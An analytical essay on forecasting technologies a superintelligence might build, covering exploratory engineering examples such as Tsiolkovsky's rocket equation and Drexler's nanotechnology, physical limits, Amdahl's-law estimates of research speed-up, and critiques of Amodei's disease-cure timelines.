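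A design that works therefore sets a lower limit on what a better inventor could do. Let F(d) be how well a design d performs, such as its top speed, and let d₀ be the design that the engineer has analysed. Then, across all the designs that nature permits:

max F(d) ≥ F(d₀)

A superintelligence could use the design d₀ or find a better one. Either way, the forecaster doesn't have to guess which design it would choose, just as the chess novice doesn't have to guess Stockfish's moves.

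The inequality holds only if d₀ works, and a large design can be unlikely to work even when each of its parts probably will. If a design has ten steps and each has an independent 90% chance of working, the whole design has only about a 35% chance. If each step also has a second, independent method with a 90% chance, the whole design's chance rises to about 90%.

### Tsiolkovsky's rocket

The standard example is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher. In 1903 he showed that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space.

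A rocket moves forward by throwing exhaust backwards. Suppose its mass is m and its exhaust leaves at a speed vₑ. When its mass changes by a small amount dm (a negative number, because it is losing fuel), its speed changes by dv. Momentum is conserved, so m dv = −vₑ dm. Adding up these small changes from start to finish gives the rocket equation:

Speed change = exhaust speed × ln(initial mass / final mass)

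Reaching orbit takes a speed change of about 9.4 km/s, including what the rocket loses to gravity and air resistance. The table shows what this requires for two fuels.

| Fuel | Exhaust speed | Initial mass / final mass | Fuel as a share of launch mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen and oxygen | 4.4 km/s | About 8.5 | 88% |
| Gunpowder | 1 km/s | About 12,000 | 99.99% |

A rocket burning hydrogen and oxygen reaches orbit with 12% of its launch mass left for the tanks, engines and cargo. A gunpowder rocket would need 12,000 tonnes at launch for every tonne that reached orbit, and no casing is light enough to hold that much powder.

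A single-stage rocket that reaches orbit can use only about 11.8% of its launch mass for everything except fuel. If the tanks and engines make up 10%, about 1.8% is left for cargo. If they make up 12%, the rocket can't reach orbit even without cargo. Engineers can solve this by dividing the rocket into stages and dropping each one when its fuel runs out. Suppose there are two stages, each supplies half the speed, and each one's tanks and engines make up 10% of the rocket's mass when that stage ignites. The cargo can then be 5.9% of the launch mass, or 5.0% if the tanks and engines turn out to weigh 12%. In Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), Drexler says that the engineers who studied the matter in the early 20th century were confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit. They could estimate the weight and strength of large aluminium structures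 that nobody yet knew how to build.

A review of *Radical Abundance* on Fourmilab points out that Tsiolkovsky didn't know how to build a rocket's engines, fuel tanks or guidance systems. He only had to show that no physical law ruled them out and that known materials would be good enough.

His result about gunpowder was also correct, but someone in 1903 could easily have overgeneralized it to mean that no solid-fuel rocket would ever reach orbit. Chemists later developed solid fuels with exhaust speeds of around 2.6 km/s, which need a mass ratio of about 37. In 1970, Japan launched its first satellite on a rocket that burned only solid fuel.

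### Clarke's satellites

In 1945, the British writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed using three satellites to relay radio, television and telephone signals around the world. A satellite about 35,800 km above the equator orbits the Earth once a day, so it stays above the same point on the ground. From that height it can reach places up to about 81 degrees away in every direction. Two satellites would leave gaps along the equator, but three can cover everywhere except the areas around the poles. Epoch AI credits Clarke with being about 19 years ahead of his time.

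Clarke got other things wrong. He imagined large space stations with living quarters, and rockets that regularly brought supplies and fresh crews. Radio equipment at the time relied on vacuum tubes, which burned out, so someone had to be there to replace them. Two years later, researchers at Bell Labs invented the transistor, which eventually let engineers build small satellites that ran for years without a crew. Clarke had also suggested that such satellites were perhaps half a century away, but the United States put the first one into a fixed position above the equator in 1964.

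Clarke was right about the function and the orbit, but his errors about the crew and the date made the project look harder than it was. We would expect errors in this direction from a lower limit on what can be built, because later inventors can replace the difficult parts of a design with easier ones.

### Probes to other galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) applied the method to spacecraft like those in Cotra's prediction. They asked whether humanity could one day send self-replicating probes to every galaxy within reach, in order to judge how puzzling it is that nobody has seen any aliens.

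Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, including making self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence, and to automate any task they can perform. For the sake of the calculation, they also assumed that humanity badly wants to colonise the universe.

The most important number is the mass of the replicator, the part of the probe that lands and builds copies. Armstrong and Sandberg took their upper limit, 500 tonnes, from a detailed design that Robert Freitas published in 1980. Their lower limit was the mass of a proposed molecular machine that is much lighter than a bacterium and that nobody knows how to make. They settled on 30 grams, partly because a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak that produces more acorns.

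A fixed launcher, such as a long electromagnetic gun, would accelerate the probes, so they would carry fuel only for slowing down. The table shows the results for three kinds of braking rocket. The last two columns show how long a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun would have to power the launches.

| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass | Galaxies within reach | Time with a 30 g replicator | Time with a 500 t replicator |
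|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 t | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 t | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The title's six hours come from the fusion row. Launching two probes at each galaxy would give them about 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules of kinetic energy. If the launcher is 50% efficient and the swarm captures a third of the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, the time is:

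1.37 × 10³⁰ / (0.5 × ⅓ × 3.8 × 10²⁶) ≈ 21,600 seconds, or 6 hours

Machines would build the swarm by taking Mercury apart. They would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface and use the power to mine material, turn it into more collectors and put those into orbit. Each round would take five years and supply more power for the next. Mercury would be gone after about 31 years, and most of it would disappear in the last four.

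The general conclusion, that a long-lived civilisation could carry out the launches, still holds even if the replicator weighs 500 tonnes. But the rockets are much further from tested engineering than Tsiolkovsky's were. The fusion probe has to start out about 450,000 times as heavy as its replicator, so Armstrong and Sandberg assume that it gradually uses its own engine and tanks as fuel. They admit that their fission rocket may be the least conservative part of the design. It is assumed to extract 90% of the theoretical energy, while current reactor designs could reach a little over 50%. At exactly 50%, the fission probe's launch mass, calculated with the rocket equation, rises from about 31 tonnes to about 3,500.

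The paper also gives little support to Cotra's schedule. It treats self-replicating machines and AI as plausible within the next few millennia, and its 31 years begin only when mining starts. However, a first spacecraft would need far less energy than a fleet for the whole universe. A one-kilogram craft travelling at 99% of light speed, with no means of stopping, has about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules of kinetic energy. Launching it at 50% efficiency would take less than a day of the world's current energy use. A single 15-tonne fusion probe would take about three years of the world's current energy use.

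### Solar power that doubles in weeks

Damon Binder, a researcher with a doctorate in physics, designed something much closer to existing technology. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, he asks how fast an economy could expand its energy supply if robots did all the work. He uses the energy payback time, which is how long a power system takes to produce the energy used to build it. A system with payback time T can't grow faster than a rate of 1/T, so it needs at least T × ln 2 to double. If T is ten days, doubling takes at least about seven days.

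Today's solar farms are built to last about 25 years, and much of their material is there for durability. Binder designs for one year instead, because a power system that doubles every few weeks would soon be mostly new. His panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots would roll out on the ground and fasten with steel staples.

Making a square metre of this film takes about 4.08 megajoules. At a sunny site, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night. The film converts 25% of it to electricity, and dirt, heat and other losses reduce the output by a fifth, leaving 40 watts. The film therefore generates the energy used to make it in 4,080,000 / 40, or 102,000 seconds, which is about 28 hours. Including cables, converters, batteries and a 1,000 km transmission line raises this to about ten days. Once Binder adds the energy used to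 build the factories and the time that materials spend in production, the shortest doubling time is about 16 days. It stays below about a month even if every transport link adds 12 days. By comparison, if an economy ran entirely on electricity from present-day solar farms, its power sector would take about 1.6 years to generate the energy used to build it.

The design relies on some technology that isn't in wide use. It assumes solar cells with 25% efficiency, which is modest because laboratory versions have reached 28%. However, a catalyst in the batteries has to last a year, and researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. Simpler catalysts could be used instead, and would reduce the share of stored energy that the batteries return only from 55% to 50%. The known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, a few doublings of the world's present power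 use, though Binder suggests extracting iodine from seawater and using cells without caesium.

His result covers the power system and the factories that make it. He thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but robots and computer chips might be slower because their supply chains are longer. The doubling time of weeks for energy therefore sets an upper limit on how fast a solar economy of this kind could grow, and other industries may keep growth well below that limit.

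### The dispute over molecular manufacturing

Cotra's other example, molecular nanotechnology, has weaker support because chemists disagree about whether its basic process could work. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler set out designs for bearings, gears, computers and whole factories with parts the size of molecules. In the basic process, called mechanosynthesis, computer-controlled devices would press reactive molecules against a workpiece so that bonds formed at exactly the right places.

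Its best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules. In 2001 he argued that such a machine would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms around a reaction. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so he thought they would be too fat to fit into the space and the atoms they carried would stick to them.

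Two years later, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presented an exchange of letters between the two men. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, molecular machines in living cells, carry out precise chemistry without them. An atom in a reacting molecule stays bonded to its neighbours, so nothing else has to hold it.

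Smalley took up the comparison with enzymes, arguing that they work only in water and that chemistry in water can't make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials that modern technology depends on. If the machine did not use water, he said, Drexler would have to explain a chemistry that nobody knew. Drexler answered that his factories would use conveyors and positioning devices, not enzymes, to bring molecules together. He said this would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. He expected about a million operations a second, with the reliability of a computer's digital switches.

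In his last letter, Smalley accepted that a robot arm could make two molecules react but said it would usually be the wrong reaction. A reaction involves many atoms moving in many directions, and an arm controls only a few of those movements. He thought the reactions that would work reliably made up "a very, very short list".

The argument about the list matters more than the one about fingers, because a factory needs very low error rates. If a part takes a million reactions and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, practically every part will contain a mistake. For 99.9% of the parts to be perfect, only about one reaction in a billion can fail.

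Chemists can estimate how often a wrong reaction would occur. If it has to overcome an energy barrier that is higher than the right reaction's by ΔE, it happens roughly this often in comparison:

e^(−ΔE / kT)

Here T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which links temperature to energy. At room temperature, kT is about 0.026 electronvolts, so an error rate of one in a billion requires a ΔE of about 0.54 electronvolts. A miscalculation of 0.1 electronvolts would change the rate nearly fiftyfold. Drexler's method allows for such errors by leaving a margin and using only reactions with a ΔE of, say, 0.8 electronvolts. Smalley's objection then becomes that too few useful reactions would meet the standard. Neither man settles that question in his letters, and answering it requires calculation and experiment for each reaction.

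Later work has settled parts of the dispute. Drexler and Smalley agreed that the fingers were impossible, so that argument doesn't count against Drexler's actual design. In 2004, Drexler wrote that no scientist had been willing to endorse Smalley's claim that controlled chemistry needs water, according to Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*. Drexler co-founded Foresight, and silence is weak evidence, but experiments also count against the claim. In 2003, researchers in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put atoms back, in a vacuum. This showed that mechanical force alone can break and make such bonds, though not that a machine could make millions of bonds of different kinds without a mistake.

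A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed molecular manufacturing in 2006 and concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". A later review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found little consensus about whether the technology is feasible, or how or when it might be developed.

There has been more progress on the route Drexler proposed in 1981. He argued that people who could design proteins could use them to build the first molecular machines, which could then help build better ones. Chemists can now design new proteins, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. In *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*, Drexler says that a long chain of developments still remains, with several more generations of materials and devices after proteins. He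 expects design to be the bottleneck and the speed of progress to depend on AI.

A forecaster should be less confident about molecular manufacturing than about fast spacecraft, because Drexler's factories depend on error rates that nobody has measured. Tsiolkovsky, by contrast, could look up the energy in his fuel and the strength of his metals.

### What physical limits exclude

Exploratory engineering sets lower limits on future technology, and the laws of physics set upper ones.

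Computing has a limit of this kind. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information at temperature T must release at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Erasing one bit at room temperature (300 kelvin) takes at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Suppose someone predicts that a superintelligence will build a room-temperature computer that erases 10²⁴ bits a second and uses one kilowatt. Erasing that many bits takes at least 2,900 watts, so either the prediction or the physics is wrong. Other designs might still do as much computing with a kilowatt, because the limit falls with temperature and applies only to erasing information. In principle, a reversible computer, which can run each step backwards and so avoids erasing its intermediate results, could use less energy.

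The laws of thermodynamics also limit manufacturing, because they fix the minimum energy for turning a raw material into a product. Binder puts this minimum at about 29 megajoules per kilogram for aluminium. Current production uses about 76, including the fuel burned to generate the electricity. A superintelligence therefore couldn't produce aluminium from ore with a hundredth of today's energy, though it could recycle scrap with less than the minimum for ore. Binder's solar design has a payback time of about ten days with today's production methods, which would fall to about three if every material took only the minimum energy.

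Inventors may never get close to a physical limit. Titanium production uses far more energy than thermodynamics requires, but Binder notes that every attempt to replace the process has failed. Intelligence might help find a better process, but the thermodynamic limit doesn't show that one exists.

People can also mistake a limit on the methods they know for a limit on all methods. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Sun had almost certainly not shone for as long as 500 million years. He based this on the energy the Sun could release by contracting under its own gravity. Kelvin did allow for an unknown source of energy, and physicists later found one in nuclear fusion, which has kept the Sun shining for about 4.6 billion years.

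### Adding assumptions about the AI

Tsiolkovsky's equation couldn't tell anyone how many engineers it would take to build a rocket. In its July 2026 essay, Epoch AI proposes a way to fill this gap:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely. For example, an interstellar probe must land in a new star system, build copies of itself from local materials and launch them at a large fraction of the speed of light.
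2. Make explicit assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control. One possible assumption is that each can replace a remote human worker and runs on a single H100, a type of AI chip.
3. Estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Analysts could vary the assumptions and see how the answer changes. Epoch AI prefers this to forecasting economic growth because a growth rate doesn't show whether people could copy their brains onto computers or whether AI could make new biological weapons.

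Epoch AI argues that analysts can reason about a superintelligence without knowing how to model one. They can start with something easier to imagine, a billion AIs that are each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If those AIs could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion much smarter AIs surely could too. Drexler's lower limit follows the same logic, but for a device instead of a workforce.

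The argument is sound as long as there are as many of the smarter AIs as there are experts, with as many laboratories and as much material. But there might be fewer of them. If each smarter AI needed a thousand times as much computing power, chips that could run a billion experts would run only a million smarter AIs, and the argument doesn't establish whether that million could outperform the billion experts.

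Even so, the smaller problem is much easier to analyse. Suppose a team estimates that a molecular factory would take ten million expert-years of design work. A billion AIs working at human speed could do it in under four days if they could divide the work perfectly. It would take longer in practice because some tasks depend on the results of others, but experiments and construction would probably still take up most of the schedule. If the team found instead that a billion experts would probably fail, a superintelligence might still succeed. Epoch AI thinks the finding would still be useful, because people could then argue about which specific abilities would make the difference.

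### What the method leaves out

Epoch AI admits that it chose the examples of Tsiolkovsky and Clarke to make its point, and that the record might look far worse if people could see all the failed attempts. People remember the designs that somebody eventually built. Freitas's probe and NASA's self-replicating lunar factory, both designed in 1980, have not been built. Nobody has shown whether they would work, so they count as neither successes nor failures. Systematic counts of past forecasts avoid some of this selection bias, but they mostly cover predictions of what would happen by a certain date, while an exploratory engineer claims only that something could be built.

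Feasibility also doesn't determine what people or AIs will choose to build. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, Drexler makes this distinction by describing his subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law" and not the consequences of human actions. Fourmilab gives the example of a particle accelerator around the Earth's equator. With unlimited money and a few decades, engineers could almost certainly build one, but nobody has tried. In a forum discussion connected with an interview by Moorhouse (2026), a reader who liked Binder's analysis thought it showed that rapid industrial growth was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was.

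The method's largest gap is inventions that depend on undiscovered science. Engineers in 1903 could not have designed a nuclear reactor, because physicists did not discover the neutron until 1932 or fission until 1938. A superintelligence that made comparable discoveries could build things that today's engineers cannot analyse.

Much of medicine isn't yet understood well enough for this kind of design. Nobody can design a treatment for ageing the way Tsiolkovsky designed a rocket, for example, because biologists don't fully understand how ageing works. Other animals still provide some evidence of what is possible, as birds did for flight. Bowhead whales are mammals and can live for more than 200 years, which makes much longer human lives more plausible. But it doesn't show that any treatment could greatly extend the life of someone who is already 60.

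## How soon after superintelligence would inventions arrive?

A forecaster can be right about what an invention will do and wrong by decades about when it will exist, as Clarke was with communications satellites. Function is easier to predict because the forecast comes true if any one of many designs works. To predict the date, the forecaster has to guess when somebody will start and how long each step to a working device will take, and a single slow step can delay the result by years.

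An AI that thinks a hundred times faster than people would produce inventions a hundred times sooner only if inventing consisted entirely of thinking.

### Where the time goes

Inventors spend their time on thinking, experiments, construction and getting permission. Greater intelligence would shorten each of these by a different amount.

| Part of the work | What takes the time | How more intelligence could help | What would still be slow |
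|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Calculating, designing, writing code, analysing results | More workers, each of them faster | Steps that depend on earlier steps |
| Experiment | Growing cells, testing prototypes, following patients | Fewer and better experiments, simulation | Cells, animals and diseases develop at their own speed |
| Construction | Making parts, building factories and laboratories | Simpler designs, robots that work day and night | Moving and processing large amounts of material |
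| Permission | Safety reviews, licences, public consultation | Clearer evidence, faster paperwork | Waiting periods set by law, human decisions |

Suppose a project takes 20 years, with eight years of thinking, six of experiments, four of construction and two of waiting for permission. If a superintelligence does the thinking 100 times faster, the experiments three times faster, the construction four times faster and the permission twice as fast, the project takes:

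8/100 + 6/3 + 4/4 + 2/2 = 4.08 years

Doing the thinking a million times faster would save only about another month. Halving the time for the experiments again would save a year.

### The speed-up formula

A simpler version divides the work into a part that AI speeds up and a part that it doesn't. Let f be the share of the original time that AI speeds up and S the factor by which it does so. Then:

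Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/S)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program will run when only part of it can be split between processors. With f = 0.9 and S = 100, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 9.2, so a 20-year project takes about 2.2 years. Even if S is unlimited, the project takes two years, because a tenth of the work still takes as long as before.

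| Share sped up (f) | 20-year project, S = 10 | S = 100 | S unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16.4 years | 16.0 years | 16 years |
| 0.5 | 11 years | 10.1 years | 10 years |
| 0.9 | 3.8 years | 2.2 years | 2 years |
| 0.99 | 2.2 years | 5 months | 2.4 months |

Nobody knows how much faster than people a superintelligence would think, but that speed would barely affect when inventions arrive unless f is close to 1. The value of f matters much more, and forecasters can study it now by looking at how projects spend their time.

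However, f describes how people work today. A better inventor might replace an experiment with a calculation, or succeed after two rounds of experiments where people would need five. Much of the disagreement about dates is about how much a better inventor could reduce the need for experiments.

The formula also applies to only one project at a time, and a whole field can speed up more than any project in it. If every new drug needs eight years of tests, companies that run ten times as many tests at once could produce ten times as many drugs a year, but the first of those drugs would still take eight years.

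### Mathematics, software, drugs and spacecraft

In mathematics, f is close to 1. Proofs need no laboratory, and a computer can check those written in a formal language. Software is similar, although programs have to run before anyone can see whether they work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes, for example, that AI researchers often wait days for an experiment to finish.

According to NDTV's *Cancer Will Be History In 10 Years*, biological testing, clinical trials and regulatory reviews take up the vast majority of the 10 to 12 years needed to develop a new drug. If AI could speed up only a fifth of a 12-year project, the other four-fifths would still take 9.6 years.

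Space hardware takes a long time to build and sometimes to test. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4.2 light years away, so a probe like the one in Cotra's prediction would take more than four years to get there, and its first signal would take another four to come back. Even if a superintelligence designed the probe in an afternoon, nobody could confirm that it had arrived and copied itself until more than eight years after launch.

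### The case for a century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, bases its estimate on the supply of researchers. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The paper estimates that the research effort AI can contribute grows at least 25-fold a year, because each year the computing power for running AI grows about 2.5-fold and AI becomes about ten times more efficient at using it. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would therefore grow far faster than it ever has.

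MacAskill and Moorhouse then use an economic model to estimate how much progress research effort would produce. The model allows for two kinds of diminishing returns: discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts. To get a century of progress in a decade, total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or roughly double every year. Even in their conservative scenario, where developers can't make their training runs any larger and AI doesn't set off a self-sustaining cycle of software improvements, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI catches up with people.

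To allow for experiments and equipment, they round the requirement up to 1,000-fold and multiply it by ten. The result, 10,000-fold, is still far below ten million.

That allowance is the weakest step in the argument, because it assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Under the speed-up formula, no amount of thinking gives a tenfold speed-up unless f is at least 0.9. But MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons to expect f to rise. AIs could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the most informative experiments, get more out of existing data, and use simulations in fields such as materials science. Experiments would also become so valuable that people would invest in more laboratories and robots to run them.

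They also argue that overall progress is an average, so slow fields don't hold it back. If mathematics, computer science and similar fields advanced far enough, there could be a century's worth of progress in a decade with none in medicine. This makes their conclusion more likely to be true but less useful for predicting when a particular invention would arrive, such as whether a cure for Alzheimer's disease would take two years or twenty.

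### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, starts from individual fields. In an essay from October 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he considers the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI". By this he means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, runs as millions of copies and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks that five factors would limit what it could do:

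- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and machines take time, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and being cleverer might not help much.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead.
- **Constraints from people.** These include laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
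- **Physical laws.** Nothing can travel faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around most of these limits over time, except physical laws. He estimates that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He argues that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than laboratory time.

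Many of the discoveries could also have come earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks there are hundreds more discoveries like this that someone could make by connecting what is already known, and that AIs could work on many of them at once.

The CRISPR example is a little too favorable, because Amodei chose it knowing that CRISPR had worked. In 1990, CRISPR was one of a great many poorly understood features of bacteria, and an AI might have had to test a lot of them in the laboratory to find the useful one.

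Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments and new equipment need a certain number of rounds of trial and error. He also thinks uploading, one of the technologies on Bostrom's list, would probably take longer than ten years even with powerful AI.

He later said, at an Anthropic event on 30 June 2026, that he did not expect this compression of progress within two years but that it might happen a decade from now, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«كلود للبحث العلمي» نموذج مطور لتسريع الأبحاث الطبية واكتشاف الأدوية*. In July he told the health news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress a year. IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reports that he blamed the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it and the infrastructure around science.

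He was bolder in a video for investors on 10 November, shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing. He said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (Financial Express, *‘Cancer, Alzheimer's will be relics of the past’*).

The deadline has hardly changed. The 2024 essay suggested 7 to 12 years if powerful AI came early, or between 2031 and 2036, and "less than a decade" from November 2026 also ends in 2036. But the newer claim is stronger. The essay counted from the arrival of powerful AI, and in it Amodei expected some rare cancers to persist and existing damage from Alzheimer's to be hard to reverse. A disease also becomes a relic only when nearly everyone can get the treatment, so the newer deadline must also allow time for manufacturing and distribution. Amodei made the newer claim to people who might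 buy shares in his company.

### The objection from clinical trials

Amodei argues that better drugs would shorten clinical trials, which some people expect to keep medicine slow. He says trials take so long mainly because most drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a large study. He is right about study size, since doubling a drug's effect typically cuts the number of patients needed to about a quarter. He also notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he speculated that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs.

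Asimov Press's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* replies that he has confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. Only about 10% of drugs that enter clinical trials succeed, and AI could greatly raise that share without shortening any trial.

Osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, is a good test of the argument because experiments on rats already predict fairly well which drugs will work. As a result, 83.7% of final-stage trials succeed, compared with about 58% across all diseases. Yet these trials typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion, because fractures are rare and researchers have to wait for enough of them. Testing a perfect drug would take fewer patients, but researchers would still have to wait for fractures in the comparison group. COVID-19 vaccines were quicker to test partly because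 so many people were catching the disease.

Drug company executives make a similar point. Dave Ricks, who runs Eli Lilly, wrote that "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent", according to Kalinic in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*. Jeff Leiden of Vertex Pharmaceuticals called the timelines "complete BS". He said Vertex had tried about 50 AI companies on some 10,000 compounds, and none had produced a working drug on its own. Vertex's experience is evidence about the AI it tested and only weak evidence about a superintelligence, but Ricks's point about human trials would apply to any inventor, however intelligent.

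Kalinic also cites an X user's calculation that the 20 most recently approved drugs took an average of 14 years to go from the first human test to US approval. At that pace, a drug that entered its first trial today would be approved in 2040, about four years after Amodei's deadline. The treatments can meet the deadline only if they are already in trials or if trials become much faster.

Clinical trials could become faster if regulators accepted an early sign of benefit in place of the final outcome. The US regulator relies on such signs for about 92% of approvals in blood cancers and about half in solid tumours. Ageing is the hardest case because it takes decades to show that people live longer. Amodei predicts in his essay that lifespans could double to about 150 years, but nobody could reach 150 within a decade of the treatment's invention, so researchers would have to judge the treatment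 by some other measure. He says a reliable biological measure of ageing may be the most important missing piece. Researchers would first have to show that changing this measure lengthens lives, which could take decades unless they can learn enough from animals and existing medical records.

### Can prediction replace experiments?

If a superintelligence could work out the results of experiments without running them, f would approach 1 in every field. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala writes that incomplete data, imperfect models and the time available for computing limit long-term predictions, but he sees no reason to think that people are close to these limits. Human experts usually imagine how a situation will develop using about three causes and six steps, while computer models can already handle thousands of variables.

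Experts learn by making predictions and finding out whether they were right. In a 2016 draft of the paper, Sotala pointed out that such learning doesn't always require new experiments. Chess players improve by studying old games and guessing the next move, and the Go program AlphaGo learned from human games and from playing against itself. He thought AI could master mathematics and software security largely from existing material, but that physics would probably need new experiments.

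The difference is whether the AI already knows all the rules. A computer can simulate Go perfectly because the rules are complete, but a simulation of the human body relies on what biologists have discovered so far. If their knowledge is wrong, a faster computer won't correct the error. Sotala was mainly asking how quickly an AI could become very capable, and his answer doesn't apply to every invention. For example, an AI could become superhuman at programming in a week and still have to wait years for the results of a drug trial.

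Biology offers evidence for both fast and slow arrival. DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that doing something comparable by experiment would have taken millions of researcher-years. However, AlphaFold learned from structures that scientists had spent decades measuring. In Dattani and Trefethen's *Will AI solve medicine?*, Saloni Dattani quotes the biologist Claus Wilke, who recalls papers from the 2000s that made several protein design problems seem solved. Two decades later, researchers are still working on all of them. Wilke thinks people have mostly applied AI to the problems where it was most likely to succeed, including those with the most data.

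Chaos is a more permanent obstacle. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson argue that individual neurons, like the weather, can behave chaotically, and they think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably impossible to predict. If they are right, a superintelligence couldn't simulate exactly how a particular patient would respond to a new psychiatric drug over the next year.

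But a clinical trial measures how often a treatment works across many patients, which is easier to predict. Heninger and Johnson accept that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system when they can't predict its exact path, although some systems change in ways that make even the statistics unpredictable. So chaos alone doesn't show that trials will always be necessary. For now, missing data about human biology is probably the bigger obstacle to predicting their results.

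### Timing complete projects

Measurements of real research projects could settle part of this disagreement before a superintelligence exists. It isn't enough to measure how much faster AI does a single task, such as analysing an image, because that gives only S. Researchers also need to time complete projects, from the original question to the confirmed result. If G is the speed-up of the whole project, the formula can be turned around:

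f = (1 − 1/G) / (1 − 1/S)

Suppose AI makes the thinking in a laboratory ten times faster and projects then take half as long. The share of the original project time spent thinking, f, is then 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Even unlimited intelligence would make these projects only 2.25 times faster unless the laboratory also changed how it works.

The most informative measurement would be how G changes as AI improves. If G levelled off near 2.25, the sceptics would be right about that kind of research. If it rose well past that, AI would be doing more than thinking faster. Perhaps it would be making some experiments unnecessary, which researchers could check directly by counting the rounds of experiments each successful project needed.

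Some laboratories could already collect such data. Fortune (2026) reported that the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute are using AI agents to reduce the delays in analysis, annotation and coordination that can stretch research over years. If those delays take up much of a typical project's time, f is higher than one would expect from picturing a biologist waiting for cells to grow.

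In medicine, it would help to record the success rate and the length of trials separately, since Amodei and his critics disagree about whether improving one would shorten the other. It would also help to follow individual discoveries. In September 2026, Mion reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* that Anthropic's AI, Claude, had discovered a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes. Amodei's argument depends on discoveries of this kind. Scientists needed about 25 years to turn the natural CRISPR mechanism into a gene-editing tool, so the time this one takes will be a useful comparison.

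## How accurate were past forecasts of technology?

Many published forecasts of technology are now old enough for researchers to check. The success rates in the main studies range from 14% to 76%. Differences in forecasters' skill explain only part of that range, because the researchers looked at different kinds of forecast and used different tests of success.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

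In 1967, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely in the last third of the twentieth century.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities rate each forecast on the list on a five-point scale. The scale ran from "Bingo", for a remarkable prediction that had come true, through "Okay", "Not Yet" and "Oops" to "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better, and about 45% of the forecasts met that standard.

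About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright argues that this was because computing and communication technologies were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, and the trend continued.

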